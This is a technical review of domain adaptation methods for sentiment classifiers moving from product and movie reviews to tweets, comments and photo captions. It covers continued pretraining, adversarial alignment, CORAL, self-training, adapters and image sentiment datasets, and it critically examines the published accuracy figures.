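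Gururangan's group brought the method wide attention in 2020. Wright (2022) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, that the group found significant gains from training RoBERTa to predict hidden words, first in text from the task's domain and then in text from the task itself.

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) compared the base version of RoBERTa, the same model after further pretraining on 60 million tweets, and a model of the same design pretrained from scratch on those tweets alone. The researchers then fine-tuned all three on about 45,000 labelled tweets from SemEval-2017. Average recall over the three sentiment classes was 71.3% for the original model, 72.6% for the one with further pretraining and 69.1% for the one pretrained only on tweets.

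The gain of 1.3 points is small, and the original model's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The gain also came from adding unlabelled tweets to a large set of labelled ones, so we can't tell from it how much they would help a model fine-tuned on reviews. They might help that model more because it has more to learn from them, or less because it has no labelled examples of the new vocabulary.

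RoBERTa's original training text already included material from Reddit, which helps explain why it gained so little from continued pretraining. Its vocabulary was also only a small handicap, since a tokenizer built from tweets split the sentiment tweets into just 1.4% fewer pieces. Continued pretraining helped more on some of the benchmark's other tasks, raising macro F1 for hate speech from 46.6% to 52.3%.

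The extra training took eight or nine days on eight graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $4,000, but others can download the resulting model. *ChatGPT in education* (2023) used a later release by Loureiro's group to pick out negative tweets about the chatbot. It reports that this version was trained on about 124 million tweets up to the end of 2021, compared with 58 million for its predecessor. Smaller amounts of text can also help. *Sentiment analysis in tweets* (2021) found that BERTweet, an encoder trained on tweets from the start, benefited most from additional samples of 50,000 tweets or fewer.

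The best evidence on adapting a classifier without target labels comes from hate-speech detection. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on each of three collections of posts, mostly tweets, and tested it on the other two, giving six transfers. Continued pretraining on the target's unlabelled posts raised the average AUC from 0.672 to 0.711. About half of the gain came from one transfer, where AUC rose by 0.122. On the other five it rose by 0.005 to 0.035.

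Fine-tuning can undo some of what an encoder learned from posts. A variant called UDALM therefore keeps the word-prediction exercise going while the classifier trains:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}}(\text{source})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{MLM}}(\text{target})$$

Shubeli and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/9, the share of source texts in each training batch. The average AUC was 0.715, hardly better than with ordinary continued pretraining. The definition of hate also differs between the three collections, and unlabelled text can't correct for that. Definitions of positive and negative sentiment probably vary less, so these gains may not carry over exactly to sentiment classification.

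### Hiding the domain from the classifier

Alignment methods are designed to reduce the divergence term in the error bound. The hope is that if a program can't distinguish the vectors of posts from those of reviews, a classifier trained on reviews will also work on posts.

The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), from Ganin's group. It has three parts. An encoder turns each text into a vector, a sentiment classifier labels the reviews from their vectors, and a domain discriminator guesses whether each vector came from a review or a post. The discriminator trains to guess well, while the encoder trains to help the sentiment classifier and hinder the discriminator. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\eta$ for the size of each adjustment, the update is

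$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{sentiment}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. If the discriminator uses hashtags to recognise posts, the reversed gradient makes the encoder record less about hashtags. This is harmless when the hashtags carry no sentiment, but the encoder may also discard useful ones such as "#fail".

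DANN has had little effect on sentiment accuracy in pretrained encoders. *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020), which became a chapter of Wright's thesis, trained DistilBERT on three Amazon product categories and tested it on a fourth. Wright reports an average accuracy of 89.5% without the discriminator and 89.3% or 89.6% with it, depending on which layer it was attached to. In rumour detection on tweets about five news events, adding the discriminator lowered F1 from 62.3% to 61.4% or 61.7%. The discriminator made the vectors of different domains more alike, but this did not reliably improve the labels.

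*Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also used DistilBERT. With book reviews as the source, DANN did 0.7 to 2.1 points worse than no adaptation on four of the five targets.

Results are better for tweets about emergencies, though the task there is not sentiment classification. In *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services*, Krishnan, Purohit and Rangwala (2020) trained an LSTM-based network on nine crises and tested it on a tenth. The discriminator learned to tell the training crises apart, so the method used no text from the tenth. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 71.9% at finding tweets that state facts, and from 56.1% to 62.7% at finding irrelevant tweets.

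With adversarial training, sentiment accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.4%, with gains on five crises and losses on the other five. The task was easier than the one in this report, since the network only had to decide whether a tweet expressed any sentiment. These tests show that adversarial training can help on tweets, but they give no reason to expect much from it for telling positive opinions from negative ones.

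### Matching averages and correlations

Other methods align domains without a discriminator, by measuring the difference between two sets of vectors and making it part of the training loss. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function $k$ that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(s,s')}+\overline{k(t,t')}-2\,\overline{k(s,t)}$$

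The bars denote averages over pairs of reviews, pairs of posts, and pairs of one review and one post. If reviews and posts are thoroughly mixed, all three averages are the same and the result is zero. If they form separate clusters, the last average is small and the result is large. Training the encoder to reduce this number brings the clusters together.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches only the way features vary together. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, look for a matrix $A$ that transforms the review features so that their covariance $C_S$ comes as close as possible to that of the target, $C_T$:

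$$\min_A\;\lVert A^{\top}C_SA-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

The method can be written in four lines of code. The program computes the covariance matrices of the review features ($C_S$) and the target features ($C_T$), adding 1 to each diagonal entry for stability. It then multiplies the table of review features by $C_S^{-1/2}$, which removes most of the reviews' correlations, and by $C_T^{1/2}$, which adds the target's. An ordinary classifier then trains on the transformed reviews.

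Suppose the features are word counts, and "great" and "slaps" often occur together in posts, but "slaps" never occurs in reviews. After the transformation, a review containing "great" also has a small value in the "slaps" column, so the classifier can learn a positive weight for "slaps".

Sun and colleagues tested CORAL on four pairs of Amazon product categories, using the 400 most useful words as features.

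| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CORAL | 78.0 |
| Kernel mean matching | 77.8 |
| Subspace alignment | 77.0 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 76.7 |
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| Geodesic flow kernel | 71.7 |
| Geodesic flow sampling | 69.6 |
| Transfer component analysis | 63.0 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no adaptation, and the best one gained 1.3 points. All three had been competitive on photographs of objects, so success with images was a poor guide to performance on text. Transfer component analysis, an MMD method, lost almost 14 points. Kernel mean matching gives more weight to the reviews that most resemble the target, without changing the features, and it came within 0.2 points of CORAL.

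CORAL still brings small gains with newer encoders. In the DistilBERT tests with book reviews as the source, a version of CORAL applied inside the network did better than no adaptation on all five targets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. But those targets are much closer to book reviews than tweets are, so these results don't show that matching correlations is enough to adapt a classifier from reviews to tweets.

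### Different class proportions

Alignment can do harm even when it works exactly as intended. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of reviews and posts that are positive, and suppose alignment succeeds completely, so that the two sets of vectors have the same distribution. Any classifier then labels the same share $q$ of both sets positive. If $q$ is higher than the true share, the surplus positive labels must be wrong, and if it is lower, the missing ones must be. The error rates $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ therefore satisfy

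$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|q-\pi_S|+|q-\pi_T|\;\ge\;|\pi_S-\pi_T|$$

Zhao and colleagues made the general form of this argument in 2019. In the data that Barnes and colleagues used, half of the Amazon reviews were positive, compared with 75% of the test tweets from SemEval 2013 and 70% of those from 2016. Because of this difference, the encoder can align the two sets perfectly only by placing some positive tweets among the negative reviews. A model that made no mistakes on the reviews would then mislabel at least a quarter of the 2013 tweets and a fifth of the 2016 ones.

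Real methods align the domains only partly, so the limit is looser in practice. Sampling the reviews to match the class proportions of the posts is a sensible precaution, but those proportions must be estimated, and the estimates are unreliable when the wording has changed too. Neutral posts make the problem worse if the reviews are all positive or negative, because alignment can only scatter the neutral posts among them.

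Equal proportions wouldn't guarantee success either. If the encoder gave positive posts the same features as negative reviews, and negative posts the same features as positive reviews, the discriminator would still do no better than chance. The sentiment loss can't correct this because it uses labels only from reviews.

### How much the encoder already covers the target

In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) examined whether adaptation depends on what an encoder already covers. They froze each encoder's weights and trained only a small network on top of it. The labelled data were about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were the 872 SST-2 validation sentences and 93 positive or negative sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news.

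The encoders included FinBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on financial text, and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a family of general text encoders. Besides DANN and MMD, the study tested a contrastive loss, which uses the labelled reviews to pull vectors of the same class together and push the two classes apart.

On SST-2, adaptation was useless. No method raised any encoder's macro F1 by more than 0.003. Tran and colleagues describe all the differences as within 0.006, but their own results include drops of up to 0.020 for the 4-billion-parameter encoder and 0.028 for FinBERT. The financial sentences gave a more varied picture:

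| Encoder | No adaptation | DANN | MMD | DANN and MMD | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 | 0.399 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.978 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when an encoder has little knowledge of the target domain and can hurt when it has a lot. In their account, DANN made the small network on top of FinBERT suppress the features that distinguish financial text, and macro F1 fell by 0.106. The contrastive loss sharpened the boundary between positive and negative without suppressing those features.

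The explanation is plausible, but 93 sentences are too few to establish it. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. Each result comes from a single run, except for the largest encoder, and the researchers tested the methods on the same sentences they used for adaptation. FinBERT could also have started with a high score because it had seen the test sentences during pretraining, a risk the paper raises for all such encoders.

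The most striking gain, from 0.309 to 0.637, may have come more from alignment correcting a badly placed threshold than from the model learning about finance. Because 61% of the sentences are positive, labelling every sentence positive would give a macro F1 of about 0.38, and labelling every one negative would give about 0.28. The unadapted model's score of 0.309 is close to the second figure, which suggests that it labelled nearly every sentence negative.

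The largest encoder's results also depended heavily on the training procedure. It scored 0.421 without adaptation, but 0.944 when the researchers used all three losses and adapted it to SST-2 before the financial text. The study provides stronger evidence that adaptation is unnecessary between kinds of review than that it works between distant domains. It includes no social-media posts.

### Robust training without any posts

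Some methods try to make a model less dependent on the details of its training data, without using any target text. Yuan and colleagues compared five of them in BOSS, their benchmark of performance under domain shift. They trained all the models on Amazon reviews, with three sentiment classes.

| Method | What it changes | Amazon (%) | SST (%) | SemEval tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 90.9 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
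| EDA | Replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words | 91.7 | 75.8 | 48.0 |
| FreeLB | Disturbs the word vectors in ways that raise the loss | 91.4 | 76.7 | 47.9 |
| Focal loss | Gives difficult examples more weight | 91.0 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| Label smoothing | Discourages very confident predictions | 90.2 | 76.2 | 46.4 |
| Ensemble | Discourages reliance on shortcuts in the data | 50.7 | 63.4 | 55.0 |

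The first four methods gained up to 1.6 points on movie sentences, but on tweets three of them became less accurate and the other gained 0.2 points. Only the ensemble did clearly better on tweets, but its accuracy on Amazon reviews, its own domain, fell by 40 points to only half, so it is hardly more robust. It may have started to label more texts neutral, which would raise its accuracy on tweets because so many of them are neutral.

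These failures fit the pattern of errors on tweets. Deleting or swapping words in a review only produces a slightly altered review, so it can't add slang, emoji or a different definition of "neutral".

### Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training treats a model's confident predictions as if they were correct labels. A classifier first trains on labelled reviews and then labels the posts. The program keeps only the posts whose predicted class has a probability above a threshold $\tau$:

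$$\mathcal P=\{(x,\hat y):\;\max_c P(c\mid x)\ge\tau\}$$

In self-training, the model labels the posts, trains on the ones it labeled with high confidence, then relabels all the posts and repeats the process. A review-trained model may confidently label "love this place, it slaps" as positive because it learned from reviews that "love" is positive. Training on that post can teach it that "slaps" is positive too. But if it is equally confident that "Great, another four-hour delay" is positive, it will train on that wrong label and become more confident in it.

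Shubeli and colleagues tried this in their hate-speech experiments, with a threshold of 0.85 and up to six rounds. Average AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. It dropped on three of the six transfers and rose on one, from 0.690 to 0.715. On the remaining two, no post passed the threshold, so the AUC didn't change.

Tri-training is more cautious. It trains three classifiers on different random samples of the source data, and each one learns from posts on which the other two agree. The same study compared it with several alternatives:

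| Method | Average AUC over six transfers |
|---|---|
| Self-training | 0.647 |
| No adaptation | 0.672 |
| Tri-training | 0.703 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.711 |
| UDALM | 0.715 |
| Training on both other labelled collections | 0.731 |
| Training on a large language model's labels | 0.861 |

About half of tri-training's gain came from averaging three classifiers, which already reached 0.688 before any training on the posts. Tri-training lowered AUC on both transfers into HatEval, one of the tweet collections. Three models trained on the same source can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that a label is right.

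Adding a second labelled collection did better on average than any method that used only BERT and unlabelled posts. Most of the gain remained when the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the largest single collection, so variety mattered more than quantity. The equivalent for sentiment would be to combine movie reviews with any existing labelled tweets before trying more elaborate methods.

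Published gains can also depend on labels that a user wouldn't have. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (2018) compares self-training, tri-training and DANN on Amazon reviews, using 2,000 unlabelled target reviews for training and another 200 labelled ones for validation. Without those 200 labels, a user can't directly check which settings help or when self-training has started to make the classifier worse.

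The largest gain in the hate-speech study came from replacing BERT's own labels with those of LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. LLaMA labelled the target posts using an instruction and two examples, and BERT then trained on LLaMA's high-confidence labels. This works better because LLaMA didn't learn from the source collection, so its mistakes differ from BERT's. However, the test posts were public before LLaMA's release, so its training data may include some of them.

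Shubeli and colleagues compared LLaMA's labels with human ones and found that even among the confident labels, 7% were wrong in one collection, 24% in another and 35% in the third. In the third, 99% of the mistakes were ordinary posts labelled as hate. AUC measures only how well a model ranks posts, so a classifier trained on such labels can have a high AUC and still flag far too many posts as hate.

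## How much does fine-tuning on labelled posts recover?

Transfer loss is measured against a model trained on posts, so fine-tuning on enough labelled posts recovers all of it by definition. The practical question is how many labels that takes. A pretrained encoder can improve a great deal with several hundred, while word-count models keep improving with thousands more. Labels from other kinds of text partly substitute for labelled posts. Most of the evidence on posts comes from tweets and YouTube comments, and none comes from photo captions.

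### Labelling, training and testing

Researchers choose a starting model, have annotators label a random sample of posts, fine-tune the model on most of those posts and test it on the rest. The annotators follow written guidelines on whether to judge the words alone or the whole post, and on what counts as neutral.

Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh*, applied this procedure to comments in Banglish, which is Bengali typed in Latin letters and mixed with English. They started from a multilingual encoder already trained to classify sentiment in mixed Bengali and English texts from Facebook, YouTube and shopping sites. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 comments from fitness channels and 1,000 from beauty channels, and a third settled their disagreements. For each category, they set aside 100 comments and divided the other 900 into five parts.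 They trained a model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

| Comments | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Macro F1, before and after | F1 for negative comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 54.3 → 78.0 | 0.44 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.36 |
| Beauty | 81.1 → 85.0 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.52 → 0.53 |

The 24-point accuracy gain on fitness comments overstates the improvement because 71% of the comments are positive. A program that labelled every comment positive would score 17 points higher than the original model and only 7 points lower than the fine-tuned one. The rise in macro F1 is a better measure. The fitness sample also contained only 21 negative comments, too few for the model to learn that class well.

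Islam and colleagues had suspected that the general model would misread fitness fans, who write long, factual questions about diets that sound flat but are meant warmly. If so, fine-tuning partly taught the model what "positive" means in this community. But the starting model was not a movie-review model, so these gains don't measure how much fine-tuning recovers after a shift from movie reviews.

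A fair test also keeps closely related texts on the same side of the train-test split. Usherwood and Smit (2019), in *Low-Shot Classification*, do this with all the reviews of a product, as the IMDb corpus does with films. Posts about the same event should also be kept together.

The labels used to choose settings also count towards the total number needed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites evidence that a large validation set makes results from a few training examples look too good. It also warns that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable, so one good run is weak evidence that the method works.

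### Accuracy and the number of labels

Accuracy usually rises quickly with the first labels and then more slowly. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) describe the curve with an inverse power law:

$$F(n)=a-b\,n^{-c}$$

Here $F(n)$ is the macro F1 with $n$ labels, $a$ is the ceiling, $b$ sets the starting gap, and $c$ sets how fast the gap closes. If $c$ is 0.5, halving the remaining gap takes four times as many labels.

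A simple model that counts sequences of two to five characters, trained on tweets in 12 African languages, reached on average 63% of its full-data score with 100 labels and 78% with 400. In 11 of the 12 languages, the score was still rising at the full training size. On Hausa tweets, macro F1 rose from 0.55 with 100 labels to 0.62 with 400 and 0.76 with 14,172. On news topics, the same model needed about 400 labels to reach 90% of its full-data score. A few distinctive words often identify a topic, while people express approval in many ways.

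English posts show a similar pattern. *FinMoji* reports that logistic regression on the words of investors' posts was no better than chance with 100 examples. The classifier needed more than 10,000 examples to pass 70% accuracy and reached 75% with 400,000.

Encoders perform better before fine-tuning on labelled posts. Usherwood and Smit trained BERT and two word-count methods on either tweets or Amazon reviews, and tested all three on tweets. The three classes were equally common, so random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

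| Training labels per class | BERT, tweets (%) | BERT, reviews (%) | Best word-count model, tweets (%) | Best word-count model, reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 46.6 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 37.3 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 39.2 |

The word-count models scored 10 to 15 points higher when trained on labelled tweets than when trained on the same number of labelled reviews. BERT's transfer loss fell from 3.2 points to 0.1, which would make labelled tweets almost unnecessary.

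That second result looks doubtful. Training BERT on ten times as many tweets barely changed its test accuracy, although its validation accuracy on one of the two tweet sets rose from 66.6% to 70.3%. With 100 labels per class, BERT trained on tweets was also more accurate on reviews than BERT trained on reviews (63.4% against 59.5%). The much larger drops on tweets reported by Harkare and colleagues are a better guide to how much accuracy encoders lose under domain shift.

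Recent learning curves for encoders come mainly from reviews. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 11 collections, six of them reviews, and tested it on held-out items from each. Average accuracy was 93.2% with 512 training labels and 94.7% with 8,192, a gain of 1.4 points from sixteen times as many labels. On six harder collections, three of which ask for a grade from one to five, the same increase in labels added 4.1 points. Three-class tweets probably behave more like the harder group. Most runs also used more than a thousand validation labels, so a run with 512 training labels usually used 1,536 labels in total.

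An older study by von Grünigen and colleagues is the most direct test of adding target labels to a source model. They trained a convolutional network on one corpus or a mixture, then added texts from the target domain. The table shows average F1 over eight targets, two of which were sets of tweets.

| Target texts added | Starting from one corpus | Starting from a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.428 | 0.514 |
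| Half as many as the source texts | 0.513 | 0.561 |
| As many | 0.534 | 0.582 |
| Twice as many | 0.557 | 0.592 |

The first batch of labelled posts accounted for about two thirds of the total gain for models trained on a single source and 60% for those trained on a mixture. Even the score in the last row is below 0.625, the average for models trained only on each target's full dataset. The fine-tuned models may have scored lower because a larger share of their training text came from outside the target dataset, or because they had fewer target texts.

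In active learning, the current model selects the posts it would learn most from, often those it classifies with low confidence, for people to label next. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) reports that active learning substantially reduced the number of labels needed. Posts chosen this way are unusually difficult, so the test set still has to be a random sample.

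### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 1,024 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,024, so training adjusts 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the number in $W$. A company that works with tweets, comments and captions could keep one shared encoder and a small adapter for each type of text.

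Adapters lose little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. In Uddin and colleagues' main tests, they were within 0.2 points of it with both 512 and 8,192 labels. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained an encoder to recognise unsafe requests to a chatbot, and it scored 84.5% with adapters and 84.1% with full fine-tuning. Choosing a better learning rate had raised the adapter's score by 1.9 points, so poor tuning can make the method look worse than it is. For models that generate text, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adapters kept a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

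Adapters also make it practical to fine-tune a larger model. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* looked at 13 tests in which a general model without fine-tuning did worse than a published method trained on a full dataset. With 500 labels plus a validation set, an encoder closed 59% of the gap and a Qwen language model with an adapter closed 97%. The adapter took about an hour on a graphics processor, compared with 22 minutes for the encoder. The tests covered several kinds of classification, including hate speech detection, so the percentages may differ for sentiment.

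### Training on many corpora at once

Labelled data from other domains are often free. SiEBERT lost only about 3 points when its developers left the test collection out of training, which suggests that a wide enough mixture can substitute for target labels. But its model card on Hugging Face doesn't give a separate figure for tweets. Two other tweet sets also stayed in the mixture when one was left out, so the result covers a new collection of tweets but not a platform the model has never seen.

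In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis*, Somani, Babare and colleagues (2026) started from movie reviews and fine-tuned a version of BERT for Marathi, an Indian language, on different combinations of four domains with about 15,000 texts each. The three-class results on general tweets were as follows.

| Training data | Accuracy on general tweets (%) |
|---|---|
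| Movie reviews | 66.5 |
| Movie reviews and television subtitles | 73.0 |
| Movie reviews and political tweets | 74.3 |
| Movie reviews, subtitles and political tweets | 74.5 |
| Movie reviews and general tweets | 75.9 |
| General tweets | 78.8 |
| General tweets and subtitles | 79.7 |

The transfer loss from movie reviews is 12.3 points. Adding subtitles to the training data recovered about half of it, even though they contain no tweets, and adding political tweets as well brought the recovery to about two thirds. Across all four target domains, adding a second training domain raised accuracy by an average of 6 points, and adding a third made no difference. The paper's summary gives higher figures, about 8 and 2 points. Each extra domain also meant more training data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

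Rizgelytė was disappointed by pooling, but how much it helped depends on the baseline. Logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 69.9% on tweets after training on all four of her other collections. That was not much better than training on her best single sources, but it was 7 points better than training on IMDb alone and recovered 40% of the transfer loss.

Von Grünigen and colleagues came closer to in-domain performance when they trained on every corpus except the target. These models reached an F1 of 0.658 on both tweet sets, only 0.076 and 0.033 below the models trained on those tweets, while no model trained on a single review corpus scored above 0.480. The training mixture included the other tweet set, but models trained on the mixture beat those trained on that set alone by more than 0.10 in both cases.

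Outside data stop helping once there are plenty of labelled posts. When von Grünigen and colleagues added other corpora to target data, average F1 fell by about 0.02, and adding movie reviews to general Marathi tweets lowered the score by 2.9 points. Vangala and colleagues pooled tweets across languages and gained 0.08 in macro F1 with 25 target labels, but nothing by 800. With the full training sets, pooling made results worse for 8 of the 12 languages. They explain that a simple model has only one weight for each sequence of characters, so the other languages help set that weight when there are few target examples but distort it when there are many.

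The same limitation could explain why pooling worked better for SiEBERT than for the Vilnius word-count models. With logistic regression, the pooled Vilnius model still trailed the tweet-trained one by about 10 points. Encoders don't have this problem, because they read each word in context. Size and pretraining probably matter as well. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared models with equal accuracy on the source reviews and found that larger models, and models with more pretraining text, generally did better on other reviews. However, greater size didn't help when models moved from SST-2's sentences to IMDb's long reviews. SiEBERT's training data also included tweets and the Vilnius models' didn't, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

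Fine-tuning may not be the best choice when the only labels come from another domain. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), general models given only instructions clearly beat an encoder fine-tuned on a different dataset.

### How fine-tuning can damage a model

Fine-tuning can make a model better on its training domain and worse elsewhere. The trouble starts with the random final matrix. If $h$ is the encoder's vector for a text, $W$ the final matrix, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), then the error signal that reaches the encoder is

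$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h}=W^{\top}(p-y)$$

While $W$ is still random, this signal pushes the vectors in arbitrary directions. This distorts the encoder's useful pretrained features, mainly for texts like those in the training data. The final matrix then adapts to the distorted vectors and may fit other texts badly. In this way, a movie-review model could lose some of the general knowledge of informal language that it gained in pretraining.

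In 2022, Ananya Kumar's group proposed a remedy for image classifiers, which is to train only the final matrix $W$ first and then the whole network. When the encoder starts to change, $W$ is already reasonable and the error $p-y$ is small for most examples, so the encoder's early changes are smaller.

Another remedy averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

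With $\alpha$ at 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and fine-tuned values. The old model must already be able to do the task, which an encoder without a trained final matrix can't. Averaging would therefore suit someone who has fine-tuned a review model on tweets and needs it to work on both. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) note in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* that earlier work had tried such methods only on models that combine images and text.

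Their own approach, prompt-style fine-tuning, avoids the random matrix. It adds a phrase such as "This movie is ___" to each review and compares the probabilities the encoder gives to words such as "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The encoder learned to fill blanks in pretraining, so fine-tuning changes less.

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five review corpora and tested every model on all five.

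| Method | Same corpus (%) | Other corpora (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Final matrix first | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Prompt-style fine-tuning | 91.6 | 89.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2 points for the prompt-style method, but that average includes tests on the training corpus. Over the 20 tests on a different corpus, the method gains 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 for training the final matrix first. The two methods perform almost equally on the training corpus, so ordinary benchmark scores would not show the difference.

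The advantage of prompt-style fine-tuning over the standard method may not last as labels accumulate. Liu and colleagues found that for BERT it had disappeared by about 130 sentiment examples. In Uddin and colleagues' tests within a single domain, prompt-style fine-tuning led by nearly 6 points with 16 labels per class, but by only 0.6 with 512 labels in all. It is therefore most attractive for someone with a few dozen labelled posts, though all the transfer tests used reviews, so its benefit on posts is still a guess.

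Islam and colleagues also avoided starting with random output weights. Their model already had an output for each of their three classes, and they copied those weights. They froze the word vectors, which hold 192 million of the model's 278 million weights, partly so they could train the model on a laptop. They didn't test the alternatives, so their results don't show how much either choice helped.

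### Emoji and text cleaning

Keeping emoji helps when posts contain them. *FinMoji* trained a RoBERTa adapted to tweets on investors' posts with and without their emoji. Keeping the emoji raised F1 from 0.84 to 0.88, and from 0.76 to 0.82 for logistic regression. Every post in this test contained at least one emoji, so the average gain on ordinary posts would be smaller. If 40% of captions contain emoji, roughly the share that *FinMoji* quotes for text on Instagram, a 4-point gain on those captions adds 1.6 points overall.

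Other common cleaning steps have less support. *FinMoji* describes an earlier experiment by Renault on a million posts by investors, in which removing common words and cutting words to their stems either did not improve accuracy or reduced it. Keeping punctuation and pairs of neighbouring words helped.

Changes that make a classifier more accurate on reviews can also make it less accurate on posts. Usherwood and Smit changed a Naive Bayes model to record only whether each word was present and to include phrases of two or three words. With 1,000 labels per class, this raised its accuracy on Amazon movie reviews from 55.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on tweets from 57.6% to 56.7%.

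## How do image sentiment classifiers fare on social-media photographs?

Image classifiers lose accuracy when they move from one photo collection to another, much as text classifiers do between reviews and tweets. Older networks score about 19 points lower on a new collection than networks trained on it, even when choosing between only two classes. Classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, lose roughly 6 to 10 points between carefully labelled collections. The evidence covers Flickr, Instagram and stock photographs better than everyday posts, because the main test set of pictures from tweets has only 1,269 images.

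### The photo collections and their labels

Photographs don't come with star ratings, so researchers need another source of labels. The easiest is the search phrase used to find the picture. SentiBank's developers combined emotional adjectives with common nouns into 1,200 phrases such as "nice car", downloaded about half a million matching photos from Flickr, and labelled each one by the adjective in its phrase. Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, built WEBEmo similarly by searching a stock-photo site for words related to 25 emotions and using the searches as labels without checking them.

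Hand labelling is slower and produces smaller collections. For *Robust Image Sentiment Analysis Using Progressively Trained and Domain Transferred Deep Networks* (2015), You, Luo and colleagues paid five crowd workers to label each picture in a set taken from tweets, called the Twitter set below. *EmoSet* (2023) describes a compromise in which people labelled 118,102 images from a pool of 3.3 million.

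A third source is the text that accompanies a picture. In *Cross-Media Learning for Image Sentiment Analysis in the Wild*, Vadicamo, Carrara and colleagues (2017) ran a text classifier on tweets and gave each picture the label predicted for its tweet. They called the resulting dataset T4SA.

| Collection | Images | Source of the pictures | Source of the labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiBank | about 500,000 | Flickr | Adjective in the search phrase | 2 classes |
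| Flickr | 90,139 | Flickr | Emotional search terms, then human checks | 3 classes |
| Instagram | 65,493 | Instagram | Emotional search terms, then human checks | 3 classes |
| Twitter set | 1,269 | Tweets | Five crowd workers | 2 classes |
| FI | 23,308 | Flickr and Instagram | Five crowd workers | 8 emotions |
| Emotion-6 | 8,350 | Google and Flickr | Five people | 6 emotions |
| WEBEmo | about 268,000 | Stock photographs | Search term | 25 emotions |
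| EmoSet | 118,102 | Social media and art | Emotional search terms, then human labels | 8 emotions |
| T4SA | about 1.5 million | Tweets | Text classifier | 3 classes |

Crowd workers label pictures by how they strike a viewer, whereas T4SA labels them by the sentiment of the tweet's text. Training a classifier on one kind of dataset and testing it on the other therefore involves concept shift as well as unfamiliar pictures.

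### Accuracy from one collection to another

Quanzeng You and colleagues trained a convolutional network on about 400,000 SentiBank photos. It correctly labelled about 72% of other SentiBank photos and 72% of the tweet pictures on whose sentiment all five workers had agreed. The network transferred less well than these equal accuracies suggest, because many of its apparent errors on SentiBank are probably mistakes in the labels, and pictures with unanimous labels are easy to classify. Since 66% of those tweet pictures are positive, a program that called every picture positive would come within about 6 points of the network.

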